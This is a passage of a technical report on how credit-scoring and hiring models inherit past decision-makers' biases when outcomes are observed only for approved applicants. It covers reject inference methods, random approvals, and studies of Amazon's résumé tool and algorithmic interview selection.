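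The CFPB bases its position mainly on the wording of the Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under housing and employment laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable". The credit law only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. Consumer groups replied that the Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in 1971, shortly before Congress wrote the credit law. They also cited a 1976 Senate report saying that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law allows disparate impact claims. Commenters on the rule pointed out that one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has held that it does, and that two others have assumed so without deciding.

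The CFPB also feared that lenders, to avoid liability, would take race into account when designing their policies. Opponents argued that intent is hard to prove and that the effects test is especially important for automated credit models.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair housing and fair lending organisations filed the first in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a statement from one of the organisations representing them.

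For now, the federal rules on student loans require evidence of intent. The CFPB commentary says that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, and that unequal treatment could arise when a lender combines them with individual discretion. A model trained on past discretionary decisions fits this description poorly, because the discretion came before the model. The commentary does not address whether a lender that knowingly copies biased decisions intends the result. The Act also protects lenders that follow the commentary in good faith from civil liability, and this protection may apply even if a court later rejects the CFPB's reading.

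Other laws still allow claims based on effects. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and states can enforce their own laws. In *Disparate Impact Lives*, a law firm's note on the Earnest settlement, Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) advised lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because states and private plaintiffs could still bring claims. The note predates the federal rule, but its point about state law still holds. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said in an April 2024 advisory that the state's existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI.

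Massachusetts alleged that using the cohort default rate broke the federal credit law, and through it state law, and that it was also an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. The CFPB's rule undermines the first argument but not the second. The federal basis for the green-card allegation is weaker, because the commentary lets lenders consider immigration status and treat a permanent resident differently from someone on a student visa. Massachusetts could still object that Earnest refused these applicants without considering anything else about them. Whatever happens to the federal rule, the settlement still bars Earnest from using the two college variables or replicating the green-card rule.

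## Credit scoring when refused applicants leave no repayment record

Earnest allegedly designed a model to repeat its earlier decisions. Credit scoring models more often predict repayment, so their labels don't record loan officers' opinions. But lenders only observe repayment by applicants they approved, so the old approval rule still determines whose outcomes the model learns from. Lenders try to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, using methods called reject inference. A few have also approved some applicants at random, which lets them test how well those methods work.

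### When approved loans are enough

Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 20 of them would default. A loan officer phones each one and approves the 50 who sound most reliable. Five of those 50 default, and 15 of the other 50 would have. A model trained on the approved loans assigns a 10 percent risk to everyone with that file. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model and lends to all 100, the default rate doubles to 20 percent, because the score was accurate only for the people the officer had picked.

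Two conditions make a score independent of the old approval rule. First, among applicants with the same recorded facts *x*, those who got loans must be as likely to default as everyone else:

P(default | *x*, approved) = P(default | *x*)

The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* can estimate exactly how well a new policy could perform if two conditions hold. The file must contain everything that drove approval, and applicants of every kind must have had some chance of a loan. The second condition, called positivity, means that P(approved | *x*) is above zero for every applicant profile *x*. If the decision-maker saw more than the file contains, the method can give only a range.

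Lenders can break the first condition without noticing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who refuse people with a court judgment for debt when the score does not take such judgments into account. The condition can also fail when a new privacy rule stops a lender from using a variable that its earlier score relied on. Deleting a sensitive variable from old records can therefore make the old rule harder to correct, because the analyst no longer knows why some people are missing from the repayment data.

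A strict cut-off violates the second condition. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examined 1.8 million applications made in 2014 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The lowest credit score among funded loans was 662, and 66 percent of the refused applications had scores below that. A model trained on the funded loans can only extrapolate to those applicants.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender whose model had all the relevant information, so only the second condition could fail. The lender went through 500 rounds of approving applicants and retraining the model on the results. The default rate among the applicants its model rated best was on average six percentage points higher than with a model trained on all applicants. Testing on approved loans hid the problem because it predicted a default rate of 1.4 percent, while the rate among new applicants was about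 21 percent.

### One area, 100 refusals

A hypothetical lender approved 500 applicants, of whom 25 (5 percent) defaulted. It refused all 100 applicants from one area, of whom 12 would have defaulted. The two groups had similar files apart from their addresses. The lender makes money on any group with a default rate below 15 percent, so refusing the whole area was a mistake.

**The lender leaves the refused applicants out.** As in the earlier district example, the model assigns people from the area the same 5 percent risk as everyone else. Adding a variable for the area changes nothing, because nobody in the training data lives there. The lender now approves these applicants and expects 5 defaults but gets 12.

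**The lender counts refused applicants as defaults.** The training data now show 100 defaults among 100 people from the area, so the model gives the area a 100 percent risk. This repeats the old rule, which now looks like a fact about repayment, and the lender refuses 88 people who would have repaid. Deleting the address would not solve this if a proxy such as the bank branch remained.

The lender approves 20 of the 100 applicants at random. On average, 2.4 of the 20 will default. In about 88 of every 100 such draws, between one and four people default, giving an estimated default rate between 5 and 20 percent. In about six, nobody defaults. Twenty loans are too few to set an accurate interest rate, but a single repayment disproves the 100 percent default figure. To use the results in training, the lender counts each of the 20 five times so that they represent all 100.

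### How reject inference fills the gap

**Reweighting** uses only approved loans but counts some more than others. The analyst estimates each applicant's chance of approval from the file, then gives each approved loan a weight of one divided by that chance. If the lender approved a quarter of self-employed applicants, each one it approved counts four times. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that this method assumes the chance of default does not depend on whether the lender approved the applicant. Reweighting also requires data on the characteristics that the old score used.

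Reweighting cannot help the 100 people in the example, because their area has no approved loans to count more heavily. It also becomes unreliable when approvals are rare. Bücker reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had approved 63.4 percent of its existing customers but only 6.5 percent of new ones. One approved borrower had to represent 307 applicants. Because the weights were so uneven, the 4,000 approved loans carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Dropping the new customers would have made the weights more even, but it would have excluded the people the bank knew least about.

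**Assigning assumed outcomes** puts refused applicants back into the training data with invented labels. Counting them all as defaults assumes that the old rule never refused a good borrower, so a group that the lender seldom approves looks riskier than it is. Medical data can contain the opposite error. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes hospital datasets that label untested patients as healthy, which makes a group that doctors seldom test look healthier than it is.

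A milder version trains a model on approved loans, scores the refused applicants and labels those above a threshold as defaults. This assumes that patterns among approved borrowers also hold among refused applicants. Another version, parcelling, sorts refused applicants into bands by score and randomly labels some in each band as defaults. If 10 percent of approved borrowers in a band defaulted, the analyst might assume 15 percent for refused applicants, because the lender presumably had reasons for refusing them. Parcelling can account for reasons that weren't recorded, but only if the analyst guesses the increase correctly. If the lender refused people out of prejudice, the increase builds that prejudice into the labels.

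**Selection models**, which follow work by the economist James Heckman in 1979, estimate approval and default together. One equation predicts who gets a loan, and the other predicts who defaults. The method also measures any link between what the two equations leave unexplained. If borrowers who got loans despite weak files default less often than their files suggest, the lender probably knew something good about them that it did not record. The model uses the strength of that link to estimate the risk of refused applicants. This allows for unrecorded reasons behind the lender's decisions, but the standard version assumes that the unexplained parts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

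A related method needs what statisticians call a shadow variable, one that helps predict repayment but had no influence of its own on approval. In 2013, Bücker and two colleagues used months at the current address at the German bank, because it had almost no effect on approval. The 2026 reanalysis found that it had almost no connection with repayment either, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. The original estimate implied that a good borrower's odds of approval were 939 times those of a bad borrower with the same file. A rough 95 percent range for that figure is 1.6 to about 630,000.

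None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked, and Bücker proves that this follows from competent scoring. If a lender approves people using the score that best predicts default, any characteristic that improves the prediction will affect approval. An analyst can avoid this problem only if the characteristic matters in a way the old score could not represent, or if the analyst wants to predict something else or study a different population. For example, a score built from straight-line effects would miss a characteristic that raises risk at both extremes. But the analyst needs some of the missing knowledge about repayment to know that such an effect exists.

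**Self-training** labels refused applicants in stages. A model trained on approved loans predicts whether each refused applicant would have repaid. The analyst adds the applicants with the most confident predictions to the training data, treating the predictions as outcomes, then retrains the model and repeats the process. An early mistake can spread because later models learn from it.

Kozodoi and colleagues' version tries to limit such mistakes. It first discards the refused applicants who differ most from approved borrowers and those too similar to add much. A simple model then labels some of the rest and adds more defaults than repayments, on the assumption that refused applicants are riskier on average. A more powerful model makes the final predictions. The approach builds on a method that *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and Lessmann, 2019)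 tested on real loans. The newer method assumes that the old rule was broadly right about who was risky and that refused applicants near the approval line resemble approved ones. If a lender had shut out an entire area whose residents' applications looked unlike those of approved borrowers, the first step could discard most of them.

### A test with 1,967 random approvals

Kozodoi and colleagues could test methods for handling refused applicants' missing repayment records because Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random. They trained models on 39,579 approved and 18,047 refused applications, each with 2,409 variables, and kept the random sample for testing. A loan counted as a default if the borrower missed payments for three months or more. The default rate was 39 percent among normally approved borrowers and 66 percent in the random sample.

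These two rates also give a rough estimate of how often Monedo refused people who would have repaid. The company historically approved between 20 and 40 percent of applicants. If 39 percent of approved applicants and 66 percent of all applicants default, then 73 to 84 percent of refused applicants would have defaulted. The other 16 to 27 percent would have repaid, so labelling every refusal as a default would be wrong for about one refused applicant in five.

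The table shows how the models performed on the random sample. The last column gives the average default rate if the lender approved only the best-scored 20 to 40 percent.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUROC | Default rate among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All counted as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Labelled by a score threshold | 0.803 | 24.6% |
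| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman-type model (two-step) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' self-training | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Counting refusals as defaults did far more harm than leaving them out. Most of the other methods made little difference, and only the researchers' own method gave a clear improvement. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which probably favoured methods that assume the applicant's file explains each decision. In the simulations, the Heckman-type model outperformed self-training once staff overrode more than 20 percent of the model's recommendations. A lender whose staff have discretion like Earnest's early underwriters had might therefore get different results.

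Better testing helped more than better training. Kozodoi and colleagues also developed a way to estimate a model's performance on all applicants without a random sample. It randomly assigns each refused applicant an outcome, using the default risk from an earlier score, and measures the new model's performance on everyone. It then repeats this with new draws and averages the results. Testing on approved loans alone typically misjudged a model's AUROC by 0.12, but this method reduced the error to 0.01. The researchers estimated that better training could increase profit by as much as 2.1 cents per dollar lent, while using the new test to decide how many people to approve could increase it by as much as 5.7 cents. Both figures use typical American loan sizes and interest rates rather than Monedo's own.

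But the test could preserve an inherited rule. If the earlier score wrongly rated one area as high risk, most of the invented outcomes there would be defaults, and a new model that repeated the mistake would look accurate. The researchers checked what happened when the earlier score had random errors or was too high or too low for everyone. They did not report checking errors concentrated in one group, the kind an old lending rule would produce. An audit would need enough randomly approved applicants from each group to compare predictions with real outcomes.

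### Ranges instead of single estimates

Without a random sample, an analyst can still calculate which default rates are possible under a stated assumption. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, sets a limit, Γ, on how far the odds of default can differ between approved and refused people with the same file. If 5 percent of approved borrowers default, a limit of 2 allows a rate of 2.6 to 9.5 percent among similar refused applicants, and a limit of 3 allows 1.7 to 13.6 percent. The true figure in the earlier example was 12 percent, which only the second range includes. Someone has to choose the limit from outside knowledge, since it cannot be estimated from the approved loans.

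In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) found that different assumptions about unrecorded factors meaningfully changed both default predictions at a large Australian lender and how well its credit scores appeared to work across sensitive groups.

At the German bank, Bücker assumed that good borrowers could be up to 1.65 times as likely to be approved as bad ones with identical files. Among existing customers, nine effects had looked statistically significant in a model of approved loans. Under this assumption, the effect of being in the worst credit bureau class was the only one whose direction was still clear from its 95 percent range.

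Mansouri compared three models on 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012, judging each by its average error on the worst-predicted 5 percent of people. On issued loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest error, 0.661. When Mansouri extended the estimate to all applicants, assuming no hidden differences between those who received loans and those who didn't, the same model had the highest error, 0.813, and another had the lowest, 0.733. But LendingClub had issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, so the estimates for them were extrapolated. The change in ranking therefore suggests that testing only on issued loans can mislead, but it doesn't prove which model was best.

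To check the method against known answers, Mansouri hid about 55 percent of the recorded outcomes in a set of loans in each of 20 trials. Whether an outcome was hidden depended on whether the borrower had repaid. With the limit set correctly, the ranges gave an answer for 37 of 60 comparisons between models, all correct, and left 23 undecided. When Mansouri instead assumed no hidden differences, the method gave an answer for all 120 comparisons across two versions of the error measure, but 16 were wrong.

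Revealing some hidden outcomes narrows the range. In the same experiments, revealing about 16 percent of them removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty when Mansouri chose the most informative cases, and 16 percent when the cases were chosen at random. This comparison understates the value of random choice because the method did not use the revealed cases to estimate the outcomes that stayed hidden. A lender that approves 20 of 100 people at random can use their repayments to estimate the default rate of the other 80. The hidden outcomes in the experiments also already existed, while a refused applicant's repayment does not exist until somebody makes the loan.

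### How many applicants to approve at random

Random approvals can also stop a mistake from continuing through later models. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) considers applicants whose creditworthiness has changed since the lender set its approval threshold. A lender that approves only people above the threshold can settle on one that is too high and approve too few minority applicants. The proposed remedy is to also approve some people below the threshold, with limits on how often this happens and how far below it the lender goes.

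The second limit saves money, but it leaves the people furthest below the threshold without repayment records. It is suited to checking whether the threshold is slightly too strict. To check a rule that excluded a whole area, the lender would have to include people from that area in the lottery even if the current score puts them far below the threshold.

*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) found that accuracy fell slightly as loan models trained on data from surviving applicants. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) later tested random approvals on three real datasets. Approving 2 to 5 percent of refused applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. Ordinary accuracy was still highest when none of them were approved, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would have cancelled the experiment. But a measure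 of how well the lender chose whom to refuse improved with the extra approvals.

About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random approvals ended in default. A lender can absorb such losses more easily on small loans than on mortgages. Defaults also harm borrowers by damaging their credit records. A lender can reduce both the losses and the harm by offering smaller loans when it approves applicants at random, although repayment of a small loan may be a poor guide to repayment of a large one.

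### Redlining maps

The best-known case of refusing credit to whole areas comes from American mortgage lending. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities from A to D for lending risk and coloured the D areas red on its maps. Its appraisers considered race among other factors, and they gave most Black neighbourhoods a D. "Redlining" later became the general word for refusing credit to a neighbourhood.

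Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, compared places on either side of the boundaries between HOLC grades. The two sides often differed before HOLC drew its maps, so they also examined places with similar gaps where HOLC had drawn no line. They concluded that lower grades reduced home ownership and house values and increased racial segregation in later decades. Some economic historians place more of the blame on the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages under its own exclusionary rules.

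A modern model could reproduce part of an old boundary even if the map is not one of its inputs. House value and home ownership, which are common inputs to lending decisions, could each act as a proxy for the old grade. If families on the red side built up less wealth because their parents could not get mortgages, they may have less to fall back on when they lose a job. A model trained on complete repayment records would then give them lower scores, and random approvals would confirm its predictions. Reject inference cannot remove a real difference that earlier refusals helped to create, because it only corrects mistaken estimates about people who never got loans.

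A researcher could test a model by scoring applicants who live near an old boundary and checking whether the gap in scores between the two sides is larger than at comparison boundaries. Repayment on randomly approved loans would help explain any extra gap. If people on both sides repaid equally often, the model would be treating the red side as riskier than it is. If those on the red side defaulted more often, the lower scores would at least partly reflect a real difference in risk, and the lender would have to decide whether to charge today's applicants for it.

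## Résumé screening: Amazon's abandoned tool and experiments with hiring records

Employers, like lenders, see results only for the people they choose, but hiring records often cover several decisions: who got an interview, who got an offer, and how managers rated the people who joined. A developer can train a model on any of these, and that choice determines whose habits the model can learn.

### Amazon's tool

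In 2014 an Amazon team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, began building programs to review job applicants' résumés. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project from the accounts of five people familiar with it. The programs gave candidates one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

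By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing computer code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

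Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to "these particular terms", but Dastin's sources said the models might still have found other discriminatory ways to sort people. The favoured verbs, for example, could have served as proxies for sex. Nobody has published a test of the edited models, so it is unclear how much of the bias remained.

Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources also said that the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and that its results were almost random, though people often cite the project as one that a company dropped because of sexism. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

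Dastin does not say what the models were trained to predict. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman assumes that the models looked for résumés resembling those of Amazon's existing engineers. They may instead have predicted which past applicants Amazon had hired, a design that can treat the same word differently.

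Suppose a company received 1,000 résumés, 900 from men and 100 from women, and hired a tenth of each group. Twenty of the women used the word "women's", and two of them were hired. The hiring rate is 10 percent with or without the word, so a model trained to predict which applicants were hired applies no penalty. Suppose instead that the model is trained to distinguish the company's 100 hires from a sample of outside profiles, half of which belong to women who use the word at the same rate as the female applicants. The word appears on 2 percent of the hires' résumés and 10 percent of the outside profiles, so the model penalizes it, even though the company hired men and women at the same rate.

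With the first design, a penalty on "women's" would mean that applicants who used the word had succeeded less often than others, but with the second, it could mean only that few women had applied. The penalty alone therefore cannot show whether Amazon's recruiters had discriminated.

### Learning from interviews at a Fortune 500 company

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used much better records. It studied 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants based only on the information submitted online. About a tenth of those interviewed joined the company.

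Li and colleagues labeled each interviewed applicant by whether they received and accepted a job offer. They avoided two common alternatives. One is to predict whom the recruiter will interview, which teaches the model to copy the recruiter. The other is to count everyone who was not interviewed as a failure, much as a lender might count refused applicants as defaults. Li and colleagues cite Rambachan and Roth, who found that these approaches tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

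Li and colleagues' own label still depends on people's opinions, because the hiring team votes on each offer. They acknowledge this and say they tested whether a model could better serve the company's hiring criteria, whatever those were.

Li and colleagues first built a conventional model that ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. It used logistic regression with the same kind of penalty on large weights as GRADE. Trained on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, it had an AUROC of 0.64. Many companies train such a model once and leave it unchanged, so it cannot correct its mistakes. The researchers therefore retrained theirs after every 100 applicants in 2018 and 2019, adding the results of people it had selected. But even the updated model chose only people it already rated highly, so it learned little about anyone else.

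### A bonus for uncertainty

The second model used upper confidence bound (UCB), which ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances. The method comes from research on bandit problems, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to choose between playing the best one so far and trying others that might be better. In hiring, the equivalent of trying another machine is interviewing someone unlike the people the company already knows about.

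The score for an applicant with recorded characteristics *x* is

score(*x*) = *p*(*x*) + α √((*x* − *m*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*))

where *p*(*x*) is the predicted chance of being hired and *m* holds the average value of each characteristic. The matrix *V* adds up how much the characteristics have varied, separately and together, among people in the training data. The square root is therefore large for applicants whose characteristics are unusual and rare in the data. It shrinks as the company interviews more people like them. The number α sets how much weight the bonus gets, and Li and colleagues used 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95 percent range.

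Suppose the only recorded characteristic is whether someone studied music, and 130 of 2,600 past interviewees did. The formula gives music graduates a bonus of about 17 percentage points and everyone else about 1 point. A music graduate with a predicted 8 percent chance of being hired scores 25, ahead of an applicant without a music degree who has a 20 percent chance and scores 21. With four times as many past interviewees and the same share of music graduates, the bonus would halve. If music graduates had done badly in the meantime, their predicted chance would also fall, and the model would stop favouring them.

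The real model used many characteristics, including education, work history, race, ethnicity and gender. An applicant of any race could earn a bonus for an unusual background, and Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average.

### Estimating how people would have done

Li and colleagues ran both models on old records, so many of the people the models chose had never been interviewed. The researchers judged the quality of these choices in three ways.

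**They compared the models' rankings with the recruiters' among people who had been interviewed.** To rank applicants as the recruiters would, they trained a separate model to predict the recruiters' choices. Among people ranked in the top half only by the conventional model, 17 percent were hired, compared with 7 percent of those ranked there only by the recruiter model. In the same comparison for the UCB model, the figures were 17 and 6 percent. This test uses real outcomes, but it doesn't measure how well recruiters had already screened out weak applicants.

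Li and colleagues reweighted the interview results, using only interviewees whom a model would also have chosen. As in credit scoring, the method assumes that recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. They think this is plausible because recruiters never met applicants and the software put most résumé details into standard fields. Recruiters could still see some details the model lacked, such as a university's name when the model had only its rank.

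Positivity also seemed to hold, since the estimated chance of a recruiter interview was not at or near zero for anyone the models chose.

The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. The researchers used these differences to test whether recruiters could spot good candidates from details missing from the data. If they could, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

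The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview but a strict one would not. An estimated 8.5 percent of those with high UCB scores were hired, compared with 6.3 percent of those with low scores. For the conventional model, the figures were 8.5 and 5.6 percent. Both gaps are small, and the UCB model's is within its margin of error. The evidence that the models would have chosen better than recruiters is fairly strong, but the size of the improvement depends mostly on the reweighting.

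The table shows the main results for 2018 and 2019. The hiring rates for the two models are the reweighted estimates.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Conventional model, updated | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| UCB model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

About 13 percent of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The conventional model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the UCB model more than doubled it. Both models chose more women than the recruiters did, so learning from past hiring did not hurt every underrepresented group.

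The conventional model may have cut the Black and Hispanic share because Black and Hispanic interviewees were hired less often. They made up over 9 percent of interviewees but under 5 percent of hires, so they were roughly half as likely as other interviewees to be hired. A model that predicts hiring will tend to lower their scores. A higher rate of declined offers does not seem to explain the gap, because a conventional model trained to predict offers cut their share even further, to under 2 percent. Interviewers may have been biased, or the applicants may have met the company's criteria less often. The hiring records are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

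Job performance would be a better test of the interviewers, but the researchers had ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Those whom recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get the top rating. The models' scores were weakly or positively correlated with ratings and promotions. This suggests that recruiters were not accepting a lower interview pass rate to get better workers, but the sample is small and includes only people who passed the interviews.

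### Removing race and setting quotas

Li and colleagues also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB model but kept variables, such as geography, that could act as proxies. The Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent, and the white share fell from 33 to 23 percent. Estimated hiring success fell slightly.

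The change for Asian applicants came partly from the bonus. They made up more than half of all applicants, so a model that could see race treated being Asian as common. Without that information, their less common education and work histories made them look more unusual. The model also stopped giving Asian applicants less credit than others for attending a highly ranked university. Deleting a protected characteristic can therefore help one group and hurt another, even when both are minorities in the wider population.

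The researchers then tried a quota, which made the conventional model choose interviewees roughly in proportion to each group's share of applicants. Only about 10 percent of the people it chose would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' result. But the researchers applied the quota to every batch of 100 applicants, so the model usually had to choose one Black or Hispanic person per batch, however strong or weak the candidates were. A quota covering a longer period might have done better.

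Unlike a quota, the UCB bonus does not guarantee any group a share. In one simulation, the researchers raised Black applicants' chances of being hired over the course of 2018 until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The UCB model detected this change much sooner than the conventional model, which rarely selected Black applicants and so had few outcomes to learn from. When the researchers lowered a minority group's chances instead, the UCB model selected far fewer applicants from that group.

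These results come from simulated changes and old records, not from a company using the method. In the main study, the UCB model could learn only from people it had selected whom recruiters had also interviewed. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre graduates for interviews when recruiters had interviewed only five of them. If those five were better than the other 45 in ways missing from the data, the model would overrate theatre graduates.

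### How inconsistent recruiters can correct their own bias

Even without a bonus for exploring, a model can sometimes discover people whom recruiters underrate. Recruiters are often inconsistent and sometimes interview people they would normally reject. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that these lapses can work like a small experiment. A model trained on the results can learn from them even if the recruiter does not.

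In Cowgill's theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between an applicant from a favoured group and one from an overlooked group. Applicants from the overlooked group are more likely to pass the interview, but the recruiter prefers the favoured group. Random influences, such as mood or the weather, sometimes change the decision. The training data record who received an offer, and everyone else counts as a failure, whether or not they had an interview.

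Let *q*, which is at most half, be the share of choices that go to the overlooked group. If members of the overlooked group pass with probability *p*₁ and members of the favoured group pass with probability *p*₀, the model gives the overlooked group a score of *q* × *p*₁ and the favoured group (1 − *q*) × *p*₀. It then always chooses the group with the higher score. The next table shows the results for pass rates of 60 percent in the overlooked group and 20 percent in the favoured group.

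| Recruiter's choices from the overlooked group | Model's score for the overlooked group | Model's score for the favoured group | Pass rate with the recruiter | Pass rate with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 12% | 16% | 28% | 20% |
| 30% | 18% | 14% | 32% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 60% |

If a recruiter never interviews the overlooked group, the records contain no evidence in its favour, and the model repeats the old rule exactly. If the recruiter chooses that group 20 percent of the time, there is some evidence but not enough, and the model makes things worse by removing the recruiter's occasional good decisions. At 30 percent, the model reverses the bias. The turning point is *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁), where *p*₀ is the favoured group's pass rate and *p*₁ is the overlooked group's. In this example it is 25 percent, but if the favoured group's pass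 rate were 50 percent instead of 20, it would rise to about 45 percent. The smaller the overlooked group's advantage, the more often the recruiter must depart from the old rule before the model corrects it.

Even when the model makes the right choice, it usually underestimates the overlooked group. At 30 percent, that group's score is only about 1.3 times the favoured group's, although its real pass rate is three times as high. The ratio of the scores matches the ratio of the pass rates only when the recruiter chooses each group equally often, as if at random. In real hiring, where other qualifications also affect the score, some people could still miss out on an interview because of this error.

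The turning point exists because the model counts people without interviews as failures. If it learned only from interviewees, as Li and colleagues' models did, it would compare the pass rates of 60 percent and 20 percent directly. It would then need only enough random interviews with the overlooked group to estimate that group's pass rate.

Neither approach works if the interviews themselves are biased enough. Suppose interviewers unfairly fail so many people from the overlooked group that only 18 percent pass. The group would then look worse than the favoured group, and no amount of inconsistency in choosing interviewees could correct that. Cowgill reaches the same conclusion in a version of the theory that includes biased grading.

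The inconsistency must also be random, not a response to information outside the file, such as a personal recommendation. Cowgill suggests that recruiters may be inconsistent enough about some characteristics, such as college major, but too consistent about others, such as race or gender.

The argument also depends on the model learning from an outcome that comes after the decision. The St George's program and GRADE learned only from selectors' judgements. Inconsistency could make those judgements harder to copy, but neither system could learn from it that a rejected applicant would have done well.

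Under this theory, high agreement with past decisions can be a bad sign. A model fits the records best when recruiters were consistent, but consistent recruiters leave records with little evidence against their biases. A developer who picks the project with the best fit may therefore pick one where the model can only repeat the old rule.

### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested the theory at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer. As in the theory, applicants without an offer counted as failures. The model used education, work experience, listed skills and the other words on each résumé, but generally no names or demographic data.

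The model scored about 40,000 new applicants over roughly a year. It gave about 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. The company randomly assigned half of those 800 to get an interview automatically and the other half to go through the usual screening by recruiters. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment, and ordinary recruiting staff did not know which applicants the model had selected.

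Recruiters interviewed about half of the second group without automatic interviews. Automatic interviews raised the share by 30 percentage points, and most of the applicants who still weren't interviewed had withdrawn. The comparison therefore shows how applicants performed when the model selected them but recruiters would have rejected them. Cowgill divides the increase in offers by the increase in interviews. For example, if automatic interviews produce 11 more offers and 30 more interviews per 100 applicants, about 37 percent of the extra interviewees passed.

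The actual pass rate was 37 percent. These applicants were 14 percent more likely to pass than those whom both the model and the recruiters chose. They accepted about 87 percent of their offers, a higher rate than in the comparison group. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive on measures that included how much code they added and deleted.

The productivity result matters because the interviewers worked for the company whose past decisions the model was trained on. If the model had only learned their tastes, its candidates might have passed interviews without being better at the job. Lines of code are a rough measure of an engineer's work, but they do not depend on whether an interviewer liked the person. The company did not reward staff for lines of code, so employees had less reason to inflate the count.

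The gains came mainly from people with unusual backgrounds, including those without referrals, experience or degrees from elite colleges. The model also increased hiring of women and racial minorities. As the theory predicts, its advantage was largest for applicants whom recruiters had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently.

Cowgill also found that the model's weights did not reliably show which applicants it helped. A model can mark down inexperienced applicants and still help them if recruiters had marked them down even more. An auditor who saw only the negative weight on inexperience would wrongly conclude that introducing the model had hurt these applicants.

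The experiment guaranteed interviews to some candidates the model rated highly but rejected no one because of a low rating. Recruiters still assessed everyone else, so the experiment did not test replacing them completely. It also covered only one job in one location. The company had no fixed number of openings and made an offer to anyone who passed, so the model's candidates did not take places from others.

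Cowgill's result differs from that of Li and colleagues, whose conventional model improved hiring success but reduced the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees. Both studies found that recruiters were poor judges of who would pass, so the difference may lie in the interviews. A model trained on interview results can correct recruiters who underrate a group if its members do well in interviews, but it will select fewer of them if they do badly, whether because of bias or for other reasons.

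### One vendor's models at 156 employers

Cowgill warns that a model also removes the inconsistency in recruiters' decisions that made it possible to learn from them. This may matter more when one vendor supplies models to many employers, because those employers are then more likely to overlook the same applicants.

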